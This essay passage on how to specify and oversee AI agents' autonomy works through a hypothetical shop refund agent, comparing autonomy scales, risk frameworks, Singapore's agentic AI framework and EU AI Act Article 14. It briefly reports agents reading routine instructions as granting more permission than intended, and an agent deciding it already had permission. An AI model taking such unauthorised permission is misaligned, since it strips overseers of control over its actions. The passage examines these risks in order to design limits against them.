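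Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, with which an outside body would certify the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit a working agent with evidence of how it behaves, and the body would run its own tests. Adding a tool could require a new certificate. The certificates could also help developers who combine agents from different companies, since agents in an all-L1 team would all wait for instructions and an all-L5 team would be hard to steer.

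The same paper gives a reason not to rely on the level alone. An agent that can earn money after one click of approval is about as risky as one that can earn it on its own, although the first is at L4 and the second at L5. If users approve almost every prompt, as Claude Code users do, certificates for the two levels might offer much the same protection.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) includes the user-role levels in a risk assessment. L1 and L2 count as low risk, L3 and L4 as medium, and L5 as high. The assessment also scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as whether its actions are reversible and how sensitive its data is. A single 3 puts the agent in the top tier, so low scores elsewhere can't offset a serious risk. For example, an L1 or L2 decision-support agent that only gives advice is still in the top tier if it handles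 regulated data.

In the seven examples Liu and colleagues give, the autonomy level never changes an agent's tier. Both L5 agents would be in the top tier anyway, because they also score 3 on dimensions such as data sensitivity or reversibility. The detailed scores determine the tier in these examples, and they can be wrong too. One example, a purchasing and payments agent, scores 1 for action authority, which the framework defines as "read-only or advisory". Full authority to carry out transactions should score 3, which would move the agent from the middle tier to the top. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective.

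### Permission and ability

The most serious objection to many of these scales is that they mix how much autonomy a system is allowed with how much it is capable of. *ARC* (2026), a framework for robots that is separate from TrustX's, calls this a category error. A robot allowed to work alone in a warehouse may need supervision in a care home, although its abilities are the same in both places.

The scale in *Data Agents* mixes supervision with ability. An L4 agent needs no supervision, and an L5 agent also invents new methods, so an inventive agent whose owner checks all its work has no clear level. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) ranks agents by how little input they need from users and how little of their code the developers wrote. These two measures can also diverge. An ordinary backup script runs every night without user input, even though developers wrote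 every line of it.

One remedy is to use two scales. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) rates an agent's capability first, then uses that rating to inform a separate decision about how much autonomy to allow. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) keeps the user-role levels for oversight and adds a scale for how far the agent's actions reach. It treats reversibility as a property of the action, whoever authorises it. Customer records with no backup are just as hard to recover if a programmer approved the deletion as if the agent deleted them without asking.

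*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates permission to take part in an action from how independently the agent may carry it out. On its scale, an agent at A1 can only analyse and propose, at A2 it acts after approval, and at A3 it acts alone within set limits. At A4 it may also delegate limited authority to other agents. A4 would be useful for the web shop's team of agents, because none of Sheridan's ten levels specifies whether a computer may pass on its authority.

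Permission should still depend partly on ability, since nobody should let an incapable agent act alone. *ARC* requires more supervised hours, fewer human interventions and more reliable fallbacks before a robot earns a higher level. This is sensible if the supervisors are paying attention, but a low intervention rate can also mean that they have stopped checking. The testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands, so an agent they supervised would have had few interventions on its record.

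## A refund agent specified by level and by explicit limits

Suppose an online shop gets 400 refund requests a day and installs an AI agent to handle them. The agent reads each request, looks up the order, works out whether the customer is due a refund, and can send the payment. The owner wants a written specification of what the agent may do alone.

The shortest specification is "level 5", which means that the agent recommends a refund and pays it if a clerk approves. At 20 seconds per request, the approvals take

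400 × 20 = 8,000 seconds

or about 2.2 hours a day. No money leaves the shop without a person's consent. But in 20 seconds a clerk can read a summary and little else. Opening the customer's photos or the courier's record takes longer, and after a few hundred harmless requests the clerk may be approving out of habit, as users of coding agents often do.

### What "level 5" leaves open

Under this label, the shop keeps the money if the clerk doesn't answer, but the label doesn't specify what happens to the customer's request. A request that arrives on Friday night could wait until Monday, expire, or go to another clerk.

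The level 5 description also doesn't cover refusals. When the agent decides that a claim is bad, there is no payment to approve, so it could turn the customer away without anyone looking at the case. Refusals would then be at level 7 or higher, even though the owner describes the agent as level 5.

Level 5 also doesn't limit the size of a refund, so one keystroke can release $8 or $8,000. Nor does it determine whether the refund can be reversed. The shop can cancel store credit until the customer spends it, but money sent to a card is hard to get back. An agent at level 5 could have access to only the order and the delivery record, which are enough for its job, or to every customer's address and messages.

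At level 5 a clerk sees every case, but nobody has to look at the cases together. Four clerks could handle thirty claims about the same kettle between them before anyone noticed a pattern.

The label also doesn't specify who may change it. A manager might switch off approvals for the Christmas rush, or the agent might decide that it already had permission. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had taken routine instructions to permit more than the company intended. A refund agent told to "clear the backlog by Friday" could make the same mistake, so its limits belong in the payment system, where the agent can't change them.

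### The same agent with explicit limits

A longer specification answers each of these questions:

| Question | Limit |
|---|---|
| Which claims? | The agent handles claims about goods the shop delivered in the past 90 days. Everything else goes to a clerk. |
| How much? | It pays refunds under $50 by itself, at most one per order. A clerk approves larger ones, and a manager must also approve anything over $500. |
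| Refusals? | It can't refuse a claim. It sends the claim to a clerk with its reasons. |
| Which data? | It can read the order, the delivery record and the customer's past refunds, but no card numbers. |
| Can the shop undo it? | Each automatic payment waits two hours, and any clerk can cancel it in that time. |
| Who finds out? | The agent logs every refund with a reason. The manager gets daily totals by product and by customer. |
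| Who may change the rules? | Only the finance manager, in the payment system. |
| What if no one answers? | After 24 hours the claim goes to a second clerk, and after 48 hours to the manager. The customer gets a message each time. No money goes out. |

The first row is the agent's operating domain, the equivalent of a robotaxi's map and speed limit.

Suppose that 340 of the 400 requests now go through automatically. The other 60 are 45 larger claims and 15 that the agent would have refused. Checking them at 20 seconds each takes 20 minutes. The shop could use some of the saved time to check each one for two minutes, six times as long. That would take two hours in total, still slightly less than before.

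On the ten-level list, the small refunds are at level 6 if a clerk watches the waiting payments, and closer to level 8 if nobody does. The written limits are the same in both cases, so the owner still has to decide whether to assign someone to watch the payments.

### Where to draw the line

The owner can do better than guess at $50. A review is worth its cost if the money it saves, on average, exceeds the clerk's wages for the time it takes. The two are equal when the refund is

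A = w / (pc)

where w is the cost of one review, p is the share of proposed refunds that are wrong, and c is the share of wrong ones that the clerk catches. A clerk who earns $30 an hour costs about 17 cents for 20 seconds. If 2 percent of the refunds are wrong and the clerk catches one in six of those, A comes to $50.

If the clerk caught half of the wrong refunds, A would fall to about $17. The more careful the clerk is, the more small claims the clerk should therefore see, though an owner might instinctively do the opposite. The formula assumes that wrong refunds are equally common at every size and occur independently, but they stop being independent once customers learn what the agent accepts.

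### Many small wrong refunds

If the average small refund is $22, the agent pays out about $7,500 on an ordinary day. If 2 percent of those refunds are wrong, the shop loses about $150. But suppose someone posts online that the agent approves a refund for anyone who writes "arrived cracked", and a thousand false claims for $45 each come in overnight. The shop would then owe $45,000, even though every refund was below the $50 limit.

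If a daily cap stops automatic refunds at $9,000 and sends later claims to the clerks, the shop can't lose more than that per day in this way. However, if false claims arrive first, they use up the cap, and honest customers then have to wait.

The cap also brings the old workload back on busy days. Suppose requests double to 800 after Christmas, and 680 of them are small. The agent reaches the cap after about 409 refunds, which leaves 271 small claims and 120 others for the clerks. At 20 seconds each, these 391 cases take nearly 2.2 hours, about as long as approving everything on an ordinary day. If the manager raises the cap every December and forgets to lower it in January, it will be too high to be a useful limit.

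Slow losses never reach the cap. An error that costs $150 a day adds up to about $55,000 a year. To find it, somebody has to check a sample of the refunds the agent has already paid. If n is the number checked and p the share that are wrong, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5 percent of refunds are wrong, checking 20 a day gives a 64 percent chance of finding at least one error on the first day and a 99 percent chance within five days. If only 1 percent are wrong, the chance within five days is 63 percent. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every wrong refund in the sample, so the reviewer should spend more than 20 seconds on each case.

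Liu and colleagues include harm through accumulation among their twelve risk dimensions, a useful reminder for an owner who would otherwise look only at single payments. But the cap wouldn't change the agent's tier, because the agent's authority to carry out transactions already puts it in the top tier.

A second agent can cause problems that none of these limits covers. GovInsider's *The next AI risk may emerge between agents, not inside them* gives the example of a customer-service agent designed to resolve complaints and a revenue-protection agent instructed not to refund above a threshold. Both may work as intended, yet one could promise a customer a refund that the other refuses. The shop could avoid this by preventing agents from promising money until the payment system has approved the amount.

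### Control and automation on separate axes

The second specification moves most refunds up from level 5, so on the ten-level list it looks like a loss of human control. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, rejects this reading in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He calls the list "mind-limiting" because it suggests that more automation always means less human control, and he admits that one of his own textbooks repeated the idea.

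He puts the two on separate axes, which gives four regions:

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Playing the piano, riding a bicycle | The usual goal, especially for complex and poorly understood tasks |
| **Low human control** | Clocks, mousetraps, land mines | Airbags, pacemakers, anti-lock brakes |

The upper right region is possible because a machine can do most of the work while a person still directs it. A surgical robot, for example, lets a surgeon make finer cuts in hard-to-reach places. The refund agent with explicit limits is likewise both more automated and easier to control. The manager can set the amounts, cancel payments and see the totals, whereas "level 5" did not guarantee any of these controls.

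Shneiderman also warns against the extreme of each axis. His example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, in which a flight-control system relied on a single sensor. The designers believed it couldn't fail, so they left the system out of the manual and didn't train pilots to override it. The shop would repeat this mistake if its clerks didn't know which refunds the agent pays on its own or how to stop it.

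Too much human control is dangerous because people make deadly mistakes that a machine could have blocked. A pilot can reverse the thrust of a jet engine only after a sensor in the landing gear detects that the plane is on the ground. Similarly, the shop's payment system could reject any refund larger than the original price, even if a clerk has approved it. Sheridan's list cannot express such a rule because it ranks what the computer may do and puts no limits on the person.

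This is a useful correction, but Shneiderman gives no units for the axes and no method for measuring human control, so two people could place the refund agent in different regions and neither could show the other was wrong. His own examples are hard to reconcile. He cites the Patriot shootdowns as a disaster of excessive autonomy, yet elsewhere lists defensive weapons among the machines that must act with little human control because there is no time for it.

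It also matters which person has control. Under the second specification, the finance manager gained control, while the clerk lost the power to stop a particular $12 refund unless they happen to look at the queue. The trade-off that Shneiderman calls unnecessary is real for any one refund, because either somebody approves it first or nobody does. The shop avoids the trade-off only by having people control the rules instead of individual refunds.

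His claim that computer autonomy was the central goal of the 1978 report is also unfair, since Sheridan and Verplank had rejected a fully autonomous robot. The criticism applies better to the short list, and best to the roadmaps that were developed from it.

### What each side needs from the other

Johnson and colleagues wanted designers to start from how people and machines depend on each other, and called for machines that are directable, transparent and predictable. For the refund agent, this means the manager can change what it does, see what it is doing and why, and know in advance how it will treat a given kind of claim.

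Their method for finding out who depends on whom is interdependence analysis. The designer goes through a task step by step and lists what the person does, what the computer does, and what each needs from the other. Their worked example is a level 6 decision. For the refund agent, the two lists of needs might look like this:

| Step | What people need from the agent | What the agent needs from people |
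|---|---|---|
| Gathering the facts | A warning when the courier's records are unavailable | The current returns policy, and news of faulty batches |
| Choosing a remedy | The other options, such as a replacement, and the reasons for its choice | Their preferences among the options |
| Approving | Its reasoning, and how confident it is | An answer, and any limits on similar cases |
| Paying | Confirmation that the money went out only once | A signal to stop |
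| Reporting | Totals and unusual patterns | Instructions on whom to tell, when and how |

Some of these needs are hard constraints, because the agent can't pay a large refund without an answer. Others are what Johnson and colleagues call soft interdependence, which is help that isn't strictly required, such as a progress report or a warning. They observed that this kind of help distinguishes great teams from good ones.

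The specification above has no row for messages about faulty batches, either to the agent or from it. Suppose the warehouse learns on Monday that a shipment of kettles has cracked lids. If nobody tells the agent, it may treat Tuesday's many kettle claims as fraud and send every one to the clerks. If the warehouse doesn't know about the fault, the agent may be the first to have the evidence, and one line to the manager ("31 claims about the same kettle since 8 a.m.") would be more useful than the 31 refunds. Without that message, the manager would see the kettle claims in the daily totals, probably a day late.

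Shneiderman argues that computers are not teammates or partners, and that designers who stop thinking of them that way will build better tools and keep it clear that people are responsible. He has a point about responsibility, because a shop that called its agent a colleague might start to blame it for refunds that the manager's rules allowed. But the method doesn't require treating the machine as a teammate, since a designer can also list the ways a carpenter and a saw depend on each other.

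A more practical objection is that the lists can grow indefinitely. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that they become much more complex when they cover more than a single decision, and the method gives no rule for ranking the entries. An auditor could check the $50 limit in a minute but would struggle to check whether the agent reports "unusual patterns".

The three requirements can also conflict with other aims. If the agent announced each of its 340 automatic refunds, it would be very transparent, but the manager would stop reading the announcements. Predictability is hard to get from a language model, which may treat two nearly identical claims differently. A limit in the payment system makes the largest possible payment predictable even when the agent's judgement isn't.

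### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has developed a framework for organisations in much the same position as this shop. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, announced it in Davos on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). A second version, 1.5, followed in May with more than ten case studies and new advice on multi-agent systems, other companies' agents and people's tendency to trust automation too much.

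The January 2026 version of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* separates an agent's "action-space" from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of things the agent may do, which depends mainly on its tools and on whether it can change data or only read it. Autonomy is how far the agent decides when and how to act, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. An agent that follows a fixed refund procedure has less autonomy than one told to use its best judgement, even if both can pay out the same sums.

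The framework describes four degrees of human involvement, adapted from the user-role scale for AI agents. The shop's second specification almost exactly matches the third, in which the agent needs approval only at critical steps. The framework's examples of such steps include a payment above a set amount.

A few pages later, though, the framework lists "making payments" among the irreversible actions for which an organisation might require approval, without mentioning an amount. Reading this as approval only above a set amount fits the whole document better than reading it as a clerk approving every $12 refund, because the framework also says that continuous human oversight becomes impractical at scale and lets users set their own thresholds for purchases.

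Several of its recommendations would improve the shop's rules:

- Nobody should give an agent more authority than they have themselves. A clerk who can approve refunds up to $500 can't let the agent pay $600.
- The agent should have its own identity in the records, so that the shop can tell its refunds from a clerk's.
- Requests for approval should be short and clear, without long logs or raw data.
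- The organisation should regularly audit how well its human approvers are doing.

The shop could do the last of these by slipping five false claims a week into the clerks' queue and counting how many the clerks catch. The result would also replace the guess of one in six in the formula for the $50 line.

The case studies in the May version come closer to a usable specification. Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes an agent that the company Dayos built for internal IT requests. Dayos sorted the requests by how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically oversee the work. The agent resets passwords by itself, proposes moderate-risk fixes for a person to approve, and may not change anyone's permissions. Permission changes are therefore at level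 1 on Sheridan's scale, where people make every decision and take every action.

Dayos audits the automatic actions "biweekly". If that means every two weeks, a similar schedule at the shop could let an error of $150 a day add up to $2,100 before anyone checked. The shop should check more often, because a refund sent to a stranger's card is harder to correct than a wrongly reset password.

Two other cases suggest further rules. Tencent's coding agent sends a suspicious command to a person even if the user has approved that kind of command before. A refund agent could do the same with a $30 claim from an account opened an hour ago. GovTech, a government technology agency, first limited its coding assistants to its own employees and to low-risk systems, and built monitoring before releasing them more widely. The shop could start with a limit of $10 and raise it as audit results come in.

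The framework doesn't specify what refund limit an organisation should set or how many refunds it should audit. That is sensible for a document that covers both hospitals and kettle shops, but it means a company can follow the guidance and still set a bad limit.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. These probably include an agent that decides who receives welfare benefits but not an ordinary refund agent, though the two could need much the same specification.

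The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. Oversight must match the system's risks, its "level of autonomy" and the context of its use. The article contains no scale of levels, so autonomy is one consideration among three. The company that supplies the system must build the oversight measures in, or identify measures for the customer to put in place, or both. The people in charge of oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

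- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware that they may come to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse what it has produced
- stop it, so that it comes to a halt "in a safe state"

The rule isn't yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adopted on 8 July, kept the wording of Article 14 but set new start dates. The article applies from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by EU product-safety law. The technical standards and the national bodies that will check compliance were both late. A system already on the market by its start date is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly, but suppliers and users of systems meant for public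 authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

The table compares how far the label, the article and the guidance answer the shop's questions:

| Question | "Level 5" | Article 14 | Singapore's January text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amounts | Open | Open | Suggests approval above a set amount |
| Data access | Open | Open | The minimum the task needs |
| Reversibility | Open | People can override or reverse the output | Approval before irreversible actions |
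| Reporting | The clerk sees each proposal | People can monitor for faults | Logs, alerts and audits |
| Who may change the rules | Open | Open | No one may grant more authority than they have |
| No answer | No payment | Open | Open in its advice on approvals |

Article 14 requires more than the level 5 label in one respect, because it covers the overseer's understanding as well as their consent. A clerk who approves refunds in 20 seconds without knowing which claims the agent tends to get wrong would satisfy level 5 but probably not Article 14.

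The requirement for a safe state also applies to refunds that are in progress when the agent is stopped. If a manager presses stop while 40 refunds are going out, some customers may already have their money while the shop's records show them as unpaid. On restart, the agent could pay them twice. A safe stop would have to finish or cancel each payment in progress, freeze the rest and record the status of each. The shop's specification has no limit that covers this, so it needs another row.

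The weakest requirement is that overseers be aware of the tendency to rely on the system too much. Being aware of a bias doesn't remove it, and the article sets no standard for how many errors an overseer should catch. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a speaker complains that people treat oversight as a panacea and stop worrying once a human is looking.

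The article sets a minimum number of reviewers for one use. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border work where it would be disproportionate. Separate confirmation also matters for the shop's rule on refunds over $500, because the second check may add little if the manager sees the clerk's approval before deciding.
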